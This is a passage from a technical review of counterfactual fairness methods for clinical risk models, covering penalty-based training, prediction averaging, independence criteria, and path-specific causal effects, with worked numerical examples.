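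The choice between penalising logits and probabilities also affects what λ means. A small gap in probability corresponds to a gap in logits about 1 / (p(1 − p)) times as large, where p is the predicted risk. In the Stanford data, 2.3% of patients died in hospital and 20.1% stayed a week or more. Near those average risks, the same small gap in percentage points adds about 50 times as much to a squared logit penalty in a mortality model as in a long-stay model, so using the same λ for both does not make them equally strict.

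### The worst of several generators

Ma, Melnychuk and colleagues penalise the squared difference between the predictions themselves, using whichever of their ten generators gives the largest average:

prediction error + λ × largest average squared gap produced by any generator.

Russell and colleagues sum the penalties across causal models, so a low penalty under one model can offset a high one under another. Using the largest penalty instead prevents this.

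Their predictor uses the covariates and mediators but not the sensitive attribute, on the grounds that including the attribute could only make predictions less fair. In the visits example, however, including the attribute makes the prediction fair, because X + A corrects for the missing visit. Without A, a fair model has to give the same score to people with zero and one visit, one and two visits, and so on, so its prediction must be constant. Dropping the attribute can therefore cause the penalty to remove useful information about how ill patients are.

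Ma, Melnychuk and colleagues also give an upper bound on the true unfairness, meaning the average squared gap between predictions for the real record and for the correct counterfactual record. Their proof adds squared distances as if they were ordinary distances, which is not valid in general. If the predictions are 0.3 for the actual patient, 0.4 for the generated counterfactual and 0.5 for the correct one, the true squared gap is 0.04, but the two squared steps add up to only 0.02. A version that always holds is

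true unfairness ≤ 2C² × average squared error of the generated mediators + 2 × penalty.

C is the most that the prediction can change per unit change in the mediators. The corrected bound still means in practice that a small penalty guarantees fairness only if the generator is accurate. A hospital can calculate the penalty, but it cannot measure the generator's error without knowing the correct counterfactuals.

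In simulated data, the generated mediators were close to the correct counterfactual ones. On a scale where the squared distance between the actual and correct counterfactual mediators is 1, the generated mediators were between 0.05 and 0.14 from the correct ones. They were more than 1 from the actual ones, so the generator had not just copied its input. The method beat its competitors on a score defined as accuracy minus a multiple of the unfairness, with multiples from 0.1 to 1.

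The evidence from real data is weaker. With US census records, a larger λ brought the predicted incomes of men and women closer together and reduced accuracy, but the researchers had to measure unfairness with counterfactuals they had generated themselves. Compared with COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict reoffending, their model lowered the share of Black defendants wrongly classed as likely to reoffend from 42% to 35% but raised the share of reoffenders missed from 27% to 30%. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalty, because COMPAS is a different model. A better test would compare the new model with the same model trained at λ = 0.

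### How the penalty weight changes a model

A small example shows what λ does when the counterfactuals are exactly right. As before, U is severity, X = U − A is the number of recorded visits, and members of group 1 stay one day longer at equal severity:

Y = U + A + noise.

The two groups are equally common, and U does not depend on A. The predictor is X + bA + c, where training chooses b and c. Substituting U − A for X gives

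U + (b − 1)A + c.

Changing a patient's group while keeping U fixed therefore changes the prediction by g = b − 1. This is the counterfactual gap. The expected outcome is U + A, so the predictor's error, apart from noise, is (1 − g)A − c. The best choice of c is (1 − g)/2, which splits the error equally between the groups and adds (1 − g)²/4 to the average squared error. With a squared penalty, training minimises

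(1 − g)²/4 + λg².

Setting the derivative to zero gives g = 1 / (1 + 4λ).

| λ | Gap g | Added squared error | Under-prediction in group 1 and over-prediction in group 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0.25 days |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.4 days |
| Approaching infinity | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 days |

Reducing the gap from 1 to 0.5 adds 0.0625 to the error, and removing the rest adds another 0.1875, three times as much.

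As the penalty weight grows, the predictor approaches X + A + 0.5, which equals U + 0.5. For a patient in group 1 with two recorded visits, the model without a penalty predicts four days, which is her expected stay, and three days for her counterfactual version. The limiting predictor gives 3.5 days for both. If the hospital uses the score to decide who needs early discharge planning, members of group 1 will get less help than their expected stays justify.

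A squared penalty never removes the gap completely at a finite λ, because its gradient shrinks with the gap. An absolute penalty, λ|g|, gives g = 1 − 2λ until λ reaches 0.5, after which the gap is zero. With Russell and colleagues' tolerance set at 0.2, the gap falls to 0.2 at λ = 0.4 and stays there at higher λ. A developer who needs to meet a stated limit may find this easier to control.

*Efficient and Interpretable Transformer for Counterfactual Fairness* (2026) suggests adjusting λ to the application, for example by requiring more fairness in insurance pricing than in predicting which customers will leave. *Learning Counterfactually Fair Models via Improved Generation with Neural Causal Models* (2025) warns that when λ is very large, a network can reduce the penalty to zero by giving everyone the same prediction. In the visits example, a constant prediction would be worse than U + 0.5,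 which also has no gap but still uses severity. Training may not find this better solution if the penalty far outweighs the prediction error. The same paper recommends comparing methods by their unfairness at each level of prediction error, since the best method at one λ may not be the best at another.

### Averaging the two predictions

Developers can also reach exact fairness without a penalty. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions*, start with the most accurate predictor, fair or not, and average its predictions for the two versions of the patient:

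fair prediction = P(A = a) × prediction for the actual patient + P(A = a′) × prediction for the counterfactual patient.

In the visits example, the average of 4 and 3 is 3.5, the same prediction that the penalty approaches as λ grows.

Zhou and colleagues prove that no counterfactually fair predictor can be more accurate than this one, under two assumptions. The background variables must be independent of the attribute, and the record together with the attribute must determine them exactly. For squared error, the unavoidable loss is

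Suppose A is a binary protected attribute, independent of the background variables U, and the model can use both. If a penalty removes the gap between factual and counterfactual predictions entirely, the lowest achievable mean squared error rises by P(A = 1) × P(A = 0) × average over U of (expected outcome if A = 1 − expected outcome if A = 0)², where both expected outcomes are conditional on U.

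In the example this is 0.5 × 0.5 × 1² = 0.25, which matches the last row of the table.

For a yes-or-no outcome and the logarithmic loss, the unavoidable loss is the conditional mutual information between A and Y given U. This measures how much information the attribute adds about the outcome once the background variables are known. If every patient in one group had a risk of 30% and every patient in another, equally common group had a risk of 20%, the fair prediction would be 25%. The average loss would rise by only 0.007, from 0.556 to 0.562.

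A small increase in average error can hide a large increase for a small group. Suppose group 1 makes up 4% of patients in the visits example, as Black patients do in the Stanford data. The fair prediction for the patient with an expected stay of four days is then 0.04 × 4 + 0.96 × 3 = 3.04 days. Predictions are 0.96 days too low for group 1 and 0.04 days too high for group 0, but the average squared error rises by only 0.038. A penalty that weights every patient equally has the same limitation, so a developer should report the error in each group alongside the average.

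The second assumption rarely holds in health records, because a list of diagnosis codes cannot determine exactly how ill someone is. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) relaxes it by holding only part of a person's background fixed, treating the rest as chance and redrawing it for the counterfactual. Counterfactual fairness then becomes demographic parity among people who share the fixed part. The developer still has to decide what counts as chance. For example, a missed appointment might be bad luck or the result of living far from the clinic.

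Averaging also requires a counterfactual record for every new patient. Zhou and colleagues show that if the generated records are wrong by at most d, and the original prediction changes by at most L per unit of change in the record, the average gap is at most L × d. In the visits example, a generator that is wrong by half a visit can leave a gap of half a day. In their simulations, adding noise to the counterfactuals made the predictions less fair and less accurate.

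Training on counterfactual records helped. Zhou and colleagues labelled each generated record with the actual person's outcome, which trains the model to predict the same result for both versions of the person. Pfohl and colleagues' second term instead uses a separately generated outcome for the counterfactual patient, so it preserves any difference in outcome that the causal model implies.

The main advantage of a penalty is that it can be applied only during training. The predictors of Russell and colleagues and of Ma, Melnychuk and colleagues need only the patient's ordinary record at prediction time, so a hospital could replace an existing model with one of them without running a counterfactual generator every night. A penalty can also cover several causal models, or apply only to pairs of factual and counterfactual records whose outcomes match.

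Zhou and colleagues also achieve partial fairness without a penalty, by mixing the fair prediction with the original one. In the visits example, an equal mixture has a gap of 0.5 and adds 0.0625 to the error, the same as a penalty with λ = 0.25. If a hospital can generate reliable counterfactuals for new patients, mixing achieves the same compromise here without retraining, and staff can adjust the mixture at any time.

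### Fair ranges and sets of predictions

Some models give a range of likely values instead of a single number. Conformal prediction sets the width of the range from the model's errors on a separate set of past cases, so that the range contains the true outcome with a chosen probability, such as 90%. This guarantee is an average over all cases, so it may not hold within every group.

The ranges can still differ between a patient and her counterfactual version. *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* corrects this by comparing each possible outcome with both predictions. If the predictions are four and three days, a stay of five days differs from them by one and two days, an average of 1.5. If the limit calculated from past cases is 1.5, the range includes every stay from two to five days. The range is the same whichever version of the patient the calculation starts from.

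In a test on the law school data with a 90% target, the standard ranges for a student and the student's counterfactual version shared about 60% of their combined span. The new method made the two ranges identical and increased their average width from 2.85 to 3.11. Combining the two standard ranges also made them identical, but increased the average width to 3.57. The researchers assumed that a causal model fitted to the data was correct. When they added noise to the counterfactuals, small differences between the ranges returned.

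The method leaves the underlying predictions unchanged, at four and three days in the example. It would help a doctor who plans around the whole range, but not a patient whose hospital ranks people by the single predicted number. Like averaging, it needs a counterfactual record for each new patient.

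## Penalties on statistical dependence

A paired penalty can only be as good as the counterfactual records it uses. Another group of methods generates no such records and instead penalises departures from a pattern that every counterfactually fair model must show in its predictions for real patients.

In the visits example, if severity has the same distribution in both groups, so do the predictions of the fair model X + A. A patient's prediction then gives no information about her group, which means the predictions are statistically independent of A. A hospital can check for independence with ordinary records. The unfair model h = X fails this check because its predictions are one visit lower on average in group 1.

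The check works because severity is unrelated to A. In other data, a fair model may have to rely on a variable related to A, and it must then show a different pattern.

### Which independence a fair model must satisfy

In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) derived the pattern for several causal structures. A fair model can use only the part of the record that A does not affect. Whether that part is related to A depends on whether the record contains causes or effects of the outcome, and on how patients entered the data.

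Suppose the record contains causes of the outcome, such as frailty that leads to a long stay. A and the length of stay may share a cause, but that shared cause does not make frailty dependent on A. Predictions based on frailty must then be independent of A, which is demographic parity.

Suppose the record contains effects of the outcome, as when pneumonia raises the white cell count. If more men than women in the data have pneumonia, men will have higher counts on average, even if sex has no effect on the count. The difference disappears among patients with pneumonia and among patients without it. Predictions must therefore be independent of A given the outcome, a condition called equalized odds.

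Equalized odds can also apply when the record contains causes of the outcome, if both A and the outcome influenced which patients entered the data. For example, a registry might enrol everyone with a long stay but mostly women among those with short stays. The men in the registry will then be frailer on average, and comparing patients with the same length of stay removes the difference. This holds only if A has no effect of its own on the outcome.

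For a yes-or-no outcome and two groups, Veitch and colleagues give one penalty for each pattern:

marginal penalty = D(predictions in group 0, predictions in group 1)

conditional penalty = the same D among patients with the outcome + the same D among patients without it.

D is the maximum mean discrepancy used in Pfohl and colleagues' autoencoder, and it is zero when the two samples match. Training requires each patient's value of A, but using the finished model does not.

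### A clinic with the wrong penalty

Suppose a heart clinic sees 100 men and 100 women. Family doctors refer men only when they are fairly sure the patient has heart failure but refer women with vaguer symptoms, so more of the men have the disease. A blood test is positive in 90% of patients with heart failure and 10% of those without it, whatever their sex.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with heart failure | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
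| Positive tests among them | 36 (90%) | 18 (90%) |
| Positive tests among the others | 6 (10%) | 8 (10%) |
| All positive tests | 42 | 26 |

A model that flags every patient with a positive test is counterfactually fair, because changing a patient's sex would not change the test result. Its conditional penalty is zero, but its marginal penalty is positive because it flags 42 men and 26 women. Training can reduce the marginal penalty by making the model also flag 16 women with negative tests, whom it could recognise from an item such as a mammogram order. These women would not be flagged if they were men, so the marginal penalty has made the model counterfactually unfair.

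Veitch and colleagues found a similar effect in a language model trained on Amazon reviews. In one test, the model predicted a review's rating. The researchers had altered the words "the" and "a" to encode an irrelevant yes-or-no label, so they knew every review's true counterfactual. A reviewer writes the text to explain the rating, so the text is an effect of the outcome and the conditional penalty is the right one. With this penalty, changing the label changed 1.4% of the predictions, compared with 2.8% for the best model trained with the marginal penalty. In a second test, where the model predicted whether a product was clothing, the marginal penalty made predictions more sensitive to swaps of positive and negative adjectives than they were with no penalty.

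The clinic example assumes that sex does not affect who develops heart failure. If it does, changing a patient's sex could change whether they have heart failure and therefore their test result, so the model in the table would not be counterfactually fair. The conditional penalty would still be zero, because it enforces equalized odds, which a hospital may well prefer, and not the 2017 definition of counterfactual fairness.

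### Conditional penalties for outcomes with many values

The conditional penalty compares groups only among patients with the same outcome, which can leave very few patients to compare. A Stanford training batch has about 20 Black patients, and on average fewer than one of them died in hospital. An outcome measured in days splits the batch even further.

In *Learning Counterfactually Invariant Predictors*, Quinzan, Casolo and colleagues (2022) use the causal graph to derive a conditional independence that a fair model should satisfy. They penalise departures from it with HSCIC, a kernel measure. A kernel is a formula that measures how similar two values are, so HSCIC can pool information from patients whose outcomes are similar, not just identical.

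Pogodin, Deka and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning*, point out that HSCIC needs three regressions, two of which have to be repeated for every batch because they involve the model's changing output. Their alternative, CIRCE, needs only one, which the developer runs before training:

1. Using a separate set of patients, predict A from the outcome.
2. For each patient in training, subtract this prediction from the actual value of A. The remainder is the part of A that the outcome does not explain.
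3. Penalise any relationship between this remainder and the model's output, taking the outcome into account.

For example, let A be 1 for men and 0 for women, and suppose 60% of long-stay patients are men. The remainder is 0.4 for a man with a long stay and −0.6 for a woman. If the model's average prediction for these patients is 0.5 for men and 0.4 for women, the average product of prediction and remainder is

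0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.024.

A simple product would be zero if the two groups had the same average prediction, even if predictions varied more among men. CIRCE therefore applies kernels to the model's output, A and the outcome, which amounts to checking many transformations of them at once. Pogodin and colleagues prove that, with suitable kernels, CIRCE is zero only if the output is independent of A given the outcome.

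*When Covariance Is Not Enough* (2026) illustrates the difference using single-cell data. When a tissue affected only a variable's spread, a penalty based on simple products failed at every strength, and adding a kernel penalty fixed the problem. But the combined method failed when the penalty weight was raised from 0.5 to 5.

On simulated data with a single numerical outcome, CIRCE and HSCIC both almost eliminated the variation between counterfactual predictions, but accuracy fell sharply. The average squared error rose from 0.0002 to 0.197 in one simulation and from 0.027 to 1.17 in another. Pogodin and colleagues had scaled the data to a variance of 1, so predicting the average for everyone should give an error of about 1, and the model in the second simulation did no better. When the outcome consisted of 20 numbers, HSCIC failed completely, while CIRCE still offered a usable compromise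 between accuracy and invariance. The other tests used images of shapes and faces, not health records.

### Training against an adversary

A developer can also measure dependence by training a second network, the adversary, to infer A from the first network's output. The first network is trained to make the adversary fail. This pushes the first network towards demographic parity if the adversary receives only the prediction, and towards equalized odds if it also receives the outcome.

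Grari, Lamprier and Detyniecki (2020), in *Adversarial Learning for Counterfactual Fairness*, use an adversary at an earlier stage. Their method still generates counterfactual records and applies a paired penalty, but the adversary is trained to predict A from the background variables inferred by an autoencoder. It replaces the maximum mean discrepancy in Pfohl and colleagues' autoencoder. An adversary can also handle a continuous attribute such as age, which has no separate groups to compare.

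Grari and colleagues measured the remaining dependence on a scale from 0 (none) to 1. On US census records, with sex as the attribute, it was 0.61 both with no constraint and with the discrepancy term, but 0.18 with the adversary. This supports the concern that an autoencoder's U may still contain information about the attribute even when training penalises dependence between them.

They also simulated car insurance customers, with age as the attribute, so that the true counterfactuals were known. The average squared difference in logits between a customer and their true counterfactual was 0.156 after training with the discrepancy term and 0.001 with the adversary. The model trained with the adversary was fairer but less accurate, at 93.2% against 99.3%.

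### Equal groups, different individuals

Penalties on statistical dependence compare distributions of predictions across groups, whereas counterfactual fairness concerns whether an individual patient's prediction would change if their protected attribute were different. In *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, Fawkes and Evans (2023) prove that a model can satisfy the independence condition such a penalty targets and still violate counterfactual fairness to the greatest possible degree.

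Suppose half the patients in each group are severely ill. In group 0, severely ill patients visit their clinic often and mildly ill patients rarely do. Group 1 lives far from its clinic, so only the mildly ill can visit often. A model flags patients who visit often.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill half | Flagged | Not flagged |
| Mildly ill half | Not flagged | Flagged |
| Share flagged | 50% | 50% |

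The model satisfies demographic parity, and the marginal penalty is zero. But every patient's flag would change if the patient belonged to the other group. As with the missed-visit and reversed models, the same data would also fit a world in which severely ill patients were the frequent visitors in both groups. In that world, nobody's flag would change if they belonged to the other group.

Fawkes and Evans show that no set of independences guarantees that any minimum share of patients would keep the same prediction if A changed. In a simple case, the flag rate does guarantee a minimum. If nothing confounds A and the model flags 20% of each group, their formula implies that at least 60% of patients keep the same result. This guarantee is weak, because those 60% may all be patients whom the model flags under neither value of A, and every flagged patient might lose the flag when A changes.

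They also show that, among causal models with discrete variables that satisfy the required independences, those in which the prediction never changes have "measure zero". A causal model picked at random has probability zero of being one of them. For almost all such causal models, a prediction model is exactly fair only if it uses nothing that A affects. If A affects the whole record, as Pfohl and colleagues assume, only a constant prediction is exactly fair. These results concern exact fairness, so they don't rule out predictions that change only slightly. Real causal processes are also not picked at random, so the exceptions could still occur in practice.

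*Learning Counterfactually Invariant Predictors* calls any model that meets its criterion "provably counterfactually invariant". This is consistent with Fawkes and Evans, who classify the paper's underlying definition as a requirement on distributions. The clinic-visits model can satisfy such a requirement while changing every individual flag. Kusner and colleagues' definition is stricter because it conditions on the patient's whole record.

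Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that their independence conditions are necessary but not sufficient for counterfactual invariance. Their penalties did reduce changes in individual predictions when the word "the" was altered in reviews, but this was a favourable case because the alteration changed nothing else about the review. In a health record, A may affect the same item in opposite ways for different patients.

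### Does counterfactual fairness amount to demographic parity?

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that the two criteria are practically equivalent. Half of their argument is that a counterfactually fair model satisfies demographic parity if the background variables are independent of A. The proof averages the definition of counterfactual fairness over all the records in a group. Kusner and colleagues had already shown a narrower form of this result.

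The other half starts with any model that satisfies demographic parity. Rosenblatt and Witter define the background variable as the model's own prediction. Changing A while holding this variable fixed cannot change the prediction, so the model counts as counterfactually fair. Even the model that flags frequent visitors would qualify by this method.

Silva (2024), one of the researchers who proposed counterfactual fairness, replies in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* that this confuses a mathematical construction with a real cause. The paper's counterexample resembles a common way of reporting laboratory results. Suppose haemoglobin is normally distributed in each sex, and a patient's score is the number of standard deviations they are from the average for their sex. The scores have the same distribution in women and men, so they satisfy demographic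 parity.

Whether they are counterfactually fair depends on ρ, the correlation between the haemoglobin a person would have as a woman and as a man. For a woman with a score of z, the counterfactual score has an average of ρz and a variance of 1 − ρ². If her score is 2, then:

- with ρ = 1, her counterfactual score is also 2;
- with ρ = 0.5, it averages 1 and varies around that;
- with ρ = −1, it is −2.

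Nobody observes the same person as both a woman and a man, so ρ cannot be determined from any data, including, as Silva notes, data from an experiment. Demographic parity implies counterfactual fairness here only under a strong causal assumption, such as ρ = 1, meaning that everyone would keep the same rank in the other group.

The first half of the argument also has exceptions. In Loi and colleagues' parole example, decisions based only on age are counterfactually fair with respect to sex but still favour one sex.

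Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that they choose the causal model themselves. Silva is right that this does not establish fairness, since whether distance kept the sickest patients away from the clinic does not depend on which model they choose. The construction is still a useful warning about audits, because developers who are allowed to choose the causal model after seeing the predictions can make any model that satisfies demographic parity look counterfactually fair.

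Rosenblatt and Witter also reran the methods of Kusner and colleagues on the law school data. One version uses the unexplained part of each student's scores, which is supposed to remove the influence of race and sex. The unexplained part of the exam score still differed clearly between groups (p = 3 × 10⁻¹⁸). The version based on an unobserved "knowledge" variable satisfied demographic parity with a typical error of 0.936, and a simple method that standardises predictions within each group did so with an error of 0.919. A hospital that can defend only the assumption that ranks stay the same may therefore do as well with the simpler method.

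Failing an independence test is more informative about counterfactual fairness than passing one. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) shows that, without confounding, counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity in the Berkeley case. Under that assumption, the overall gap between men's and women's admission rates is enough to reject counterfactual fairness, even though the gap disappeared within departments.

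### Matching the group criterion to the source of bias

Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, identify conditions under which a group criterion is equivalent to counterfactual fairness. Which group criterion is equivalent depends on how A became associated with the recorded outcome.

| Source of the association | Clinical example | Matching criterion |
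|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | Doctors record a disease less often in Black patients who have it | Demographic parity |
| Selection on the outcome | The data include only patients who had laboratory tests, which are more common among sick and richer patients | Equalized odds |
| Selection on the inputs | A clinic accepts patients according to their earlier test results and insurance | Calibration |

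Calibration here means that patients with the same prediction have the same outcome rate in every group.

To test the theory, Anthis and Veitch added an artificial attribute to US census records and introduced each kind of bias in turn. They then built a counterfactually fair model by averaging predictions across the two values of the attribute. The table shows how far the model was from meeting each criterion, where zero means it met the criterion exactly.

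| Bias introduced | Demographic parity | Equalized odds | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | −0.0005 | 0.091 | −0.816 |
| Selection on the outcome | 0.132 | −0.002 | 0.223 |
| Selection on the inputs | 0.143 | 0.079 | 0.004 |

In each row, the model nearly met the matching criterion and clearly missed the others. With measurement error, it was less accurate than an ordinary model on the biased data (77.0% against 82.8%) but more accurate on data without the bias (82.0% against 80.3%). Comparing models only on biased records can therefore make fairness seem to reduce accuracy more than it does.

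The experiment started with a fair model and checked the group criteria. Training with a penalty does the reverse, enforcing a group criterion that is meant to produce a fair model. Anthis and Veitch's proof covers this direction only if no causal effects happen to cancel out. In the clinic-visits example they do cancel, because group membership adds as many flags as it removes. Training with a penalty makes the no-cancellation assumption harder to defend, because any way of equalising the groups lowers the penalty, including cancellation.

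The theory also assumes that A does not affect the true outcome, which is false if poverty or poor access to care makes one group sicker. One hospital's data may combine missed diagnoses with selective testing, and then none of the three criteria need match counterfactual fairness.

### Demographic parity among similar patients

*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* partly resolves the dispute, because its version of counterfactual fairness is equivalent to demographic parity among patients with the same underlying condition. In the clinic-visits example, the model flags all the severely ill patients in group 0 and none of those in group 1, so it fails this criterion.

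The paper simulates such a case, in which a feature rises with the underlying condition in one group and falls in the other. Enforcing overall parity left a quarter of the original counterfactual unfairness. Enforcing parity among people with the same condition removed the unfairness, but prediction error was 18% higher than under overall parity.

On the law school data, the paper first estimated each student's underlying ability with a causal model like the one used by Kusner and colleagues. Overall parity left 8.8% of the original unfairness and the conditional method left 0.9%, with almost the same prediction error. When an autoencoder estimated ability instead, the conditional method left 20% of the original unfairness, while overall parity increased unfairness to 16.6 times its original level.

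The equivalence assumes that the record and A together determine the underlying condition exactly. But a hospital has to estimate the condition, and the test can be no more accurate than that estimate. If the hospital treated frequent visits as a sign of severe illness in both groups, the clinic-visits model would pass the test, because it would appear to flag every severely ill patient and nobody else.

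## Penalties on chosen causal paths

Paired penalties and penalties on statistical dependence push a model towards ignoring everything the sensitive attribute affects. A hospital may want to remove only part of that influence. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen by shining light through the skin, tend to read too high in patients with darker skin. If doctors use the reading to decide who needs a ventilator, race affects the decision through a device fault, and a developer has good reason to remove that effect. But race may also affect the decision through exposure to polluted air that has damaged some patients' lungs, and a model that ignored this damage would put them in danger.

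In *Path-Specific Effects for Pulse-Oximetry Guided Decisions in Critical Care*, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used two large intensive care databases to estimate the influence that passes through oxygen readings. They found little effect on whether patients received invasive ventilation, but a larger effect on how long it lasted.

Nabi and Shpitser (2018) introduced the idea of judging a model by particular causal paths, and *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024) adopts their approach. Chiappa (2019) also used path-specific effects to measure potentially discriminatory influences, according to *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025). Which paths the developer treats as unfair depends on ethics and the setting. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) shows that path-specific fairness becomes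 counterfactual fairness if the developer counts every path from the attribute as unfair and conditions on the whole record.

### Direct, indirect and spurious effects

Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, sort variables into the sensitive attribute, the outcome, mediators and confounders. Confounders here are variables that affect the outcome and are associated with the attribute but not caused by it.

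Suppose a patient's expected hospital stay in days is

4 + 0.5A + 2N + 2Z.

As in the home-care example, N is 1 for patients in neighbourhoods with few home-care agencies. Z is 1 for patients over 65. In group 1, 70% of patients live in such neighbourhoods and 60% are over 65. In group 0, the figures are 20% and 40%. Group membership affects where patients live but not their age. The average stay is 7.1 days in group 1 and 5.2 days in group 0, and the gap of 1.9 days has three parts.

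| Effect | What it compares | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Natural direct effect | A changes from 0 to 1, while each patient's neighbourhood stays as it would be in group 0 | 0.5 |
| Natural indirect effect | A stays at 1, while the neighbourhood changes to what it would be in group 1 | 2 × (0.7 − 0.2) = 1.0 |
| Spurious effect | The two groups' different ages | 2 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.4 |

Some articles reverse the sign of the indirect effect. Plečko and Bareinboim calculate it from group 1 to group 0, which gives −1.0 here, and subtract it from the direct effect to get the total effect. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026) does the same.

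Different combinations of these parts can produce the same overall gap. In an invented example from Plečko and Bareinboim, a university admits 80% of science applicants and 10% of arts applicants, regardless of sex. If 70% of men and 50% of women apply for science, men's admission rate is 14 percentage points higher. A university that ignored the department and gave men a 14-point advantage would have the same gap.

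Flipping the attribute is the right way to measure a model's direct effect because it leaves the mediators unchanged, though it is a poor test of counterfactual fairness. A model that does not take the attribute as an input therefore has no direct effect, as *Learning Individually Fair Classifier with Path-Specific Causal-Effect Constraint* (2020) notes.

The natural effects are averages, so opposite effects can cancel out. Plečko and Bareinboim describe a company where young women are 20 percentage points less likely to be hired than young men, and older men are 20 percentage points less likely to be hired than older women. If the two age groups are equally large, the natural direct effect is zero, even though sex affects hiring decisions in both. A penalty on this effect would leave the company's practice unchanged.

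### Early penalties on direct effects

In February 2020, Di Stefano, Hickey and Vasileiou proposed a penalty on direct effects in *Counterfactual fairness: removing direct effects through regularization*. *Learning Individually Fair Classifier with Path-Specific Causal-Effect Constraint* appeared the same month.

Di Stefano and colleagues use the controlled direct effect, which holds the mediators at chosen values. Suppose being in group 1 adds half a day to a stay, but only in neighbourhoods with few agencies. The controlled direct effect is 0.5 days in those neighbourhoods and zero elsewhere. The natural direct effect averages over where members of group 0 live, so if 20% of them live in neighbourhoods with few agencies, it is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 days.

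Their model does not take the attribute as an input, so its own direct effect is already zero. But the outcomes it learns from may contain a direct effect, and the model can reproduce that effect through inputs correlated with the attribute. The method has three steps:

1. Estimate each person's propensity score, which is the probability of belonging to group 1 given the other inputs.
2. Estimate how the outcome depends on this score and on the person's group, then remove the direct effect to obtain a fair target.
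3. During training, fit a similar regression to the model's predictions. Penalise any dependence on group, and any dependence on the score that is stronger than in the fair target.

In theory, among people with the same propensity score, both groups have the same mix of inputs, so predictions made from those inputs should not differ by group. Most of the effect must therefore come from limiting how strongly predictions follow the score.

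Di Stefano and colleagues tested the penalty on simulated data that included two proxies, variables related to the group but with no effect on the outcome. The penalty pushed the model's weights on the proxies towards zero and kept those on the real mediators close to their true values. They also tested it on the records of 71,809 bank customers, with age as the attribute. The penalty reduced the gap between the shares of older and younger people classed as safe borrowers from 28 to 9 percentage points. Precision, the share of customers classed as safe who did repay, fell from 96% to 89%. None of the tests used health data.

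Di Stefano and colleagues warn that the method counts any influence through a missing mediator as a direct effect. If a hospital's data omit neighbourhood, for example, the extra day that group 1 spends waiting for home care will look like an effect of race itself.

### A separate penalty for each effect

Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, penalise all three kinds of effect. Training minimises

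prediction error
+ λ × (direct effect − target)²
+ λ × (indirect effect − target)²
+ λ × (spurious effect − target)², with one such term for each group.

The target is zero for an effect the developer considers unfair. For a permitted effect, the target is its size in the data, which stops the model from exaggerating it.

The hospital-stay example shows why permitted effects need a target. Leaving A out of the model removes the direct effect, but if the groups are equally large, ordinary regression raises the weight on neighbourhood from 2 to about 2.24 because neighbourhood partly stands in for A. The indirect effect therefore grows from 1.0 to 1.12 days. A penalty with a target of 1.0 discourages this increase.

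To choose λ, Plečko and Bareinboim train the model at the middle of a range of values and test on held-out data whether any effect differs significantly from its target. If one does, they try a larger λ, and otherwise a smaller one, until the range is narrow. If the held-out data include few patients from a minority group, the test can easily miss a real effect, and the search may end with too weak a penalty.

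A more basic problem is that a direct effect is sometimes a correction. In the visits example, the fair model X + A has a direct effect of 1, which makes up for the missing visit, and an indirect effect of −1, so the two cancel. A developer who removes the direct effect and permits the indirect one gets the unfair model h = X. Removing both leaves only a constant prediction. Similarly, a penalty on the direct effect of sex would remove the sex term from the kidney function equation, although it corrects for differences in muscle.

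### Sorting a health record into four groups

Kashyap, Matijevic and colleagues (2026), in *A pipeline for enabling path-specific causal fairness in observational health data*, applied this framework to four diseases. They sorted the records as follows:

- The sensitive attribute is sex for heart attack and lupus, and race (Black or white) for type 2 diabetes and schizophrenia.
- The confounders are other demographic details, any illnesses known at the start of a visit, and how often the patient uses health care.
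- The mediators are the rest of the clinical record, including diagnoses, drugs, procedures and laboratory tests.
- The outcome is a later diagnosis of the disease.

Kashyap and colleagues measure health care use by visits per year and treat it as a stand-in for things the record does not contain, such as access to care and trust in doctors.

The scheme saves the developer from drawing an arrow between every pair of items, but it combines all the mediators into one indirect path. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* criticises indirect effects for mixing fair and unfair influences. In its hiring example, gender may fairly affect a decision through education but not through hobbies. Similarly, the indirect effect of sex on a heart attack prediction could include both a real difference in artery disease and doctors' reluctance to order tests for women. A penalty on the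 indirect effect reduces their combined influence without distinguishing between them.

### Estimation with hundreds of mediators

Kashyap and colleagues estimate the effects using doubly robust estimation, which combines models that predict the outcome with models that predict group membership. In theory, the result is correct if either set of models is correct. They tested the method on simulated records where they knew the true effects, and found large errors with 500 or more mediators.

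To address this, they kept only the mediators that matter most for predicting the outcome. They identified these by permutation importance, which means shuffling the values of one variable at a time among patients and measuring how much worse the predictions become. The table gives the average error, as a percentage of the true effect, with all mediators and with only the top fifth.

| Mediators | Patients | Direct, all | Direct, top fifth | Indirect, all | Indirect, top fifth |
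|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | 10,000 | 79% | 46% | 124% | 78% |
| 750 | 100,000 | 32% | 11% | 53% | 18% |
| 1,250 | 100,000 | 10% | 32% | 30% | 93% |
| 1,750 | 100,000 | 26% | 7% | 51% | 12% |

The remedy usually helped, but with 1,250 mediators and 100,000 patients it roughly tripled both errors. A hospital cannot tell from its own data whether the remedy would help or make the errors worse, because it doesn't know the true effects.

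### Four diseases in two databases

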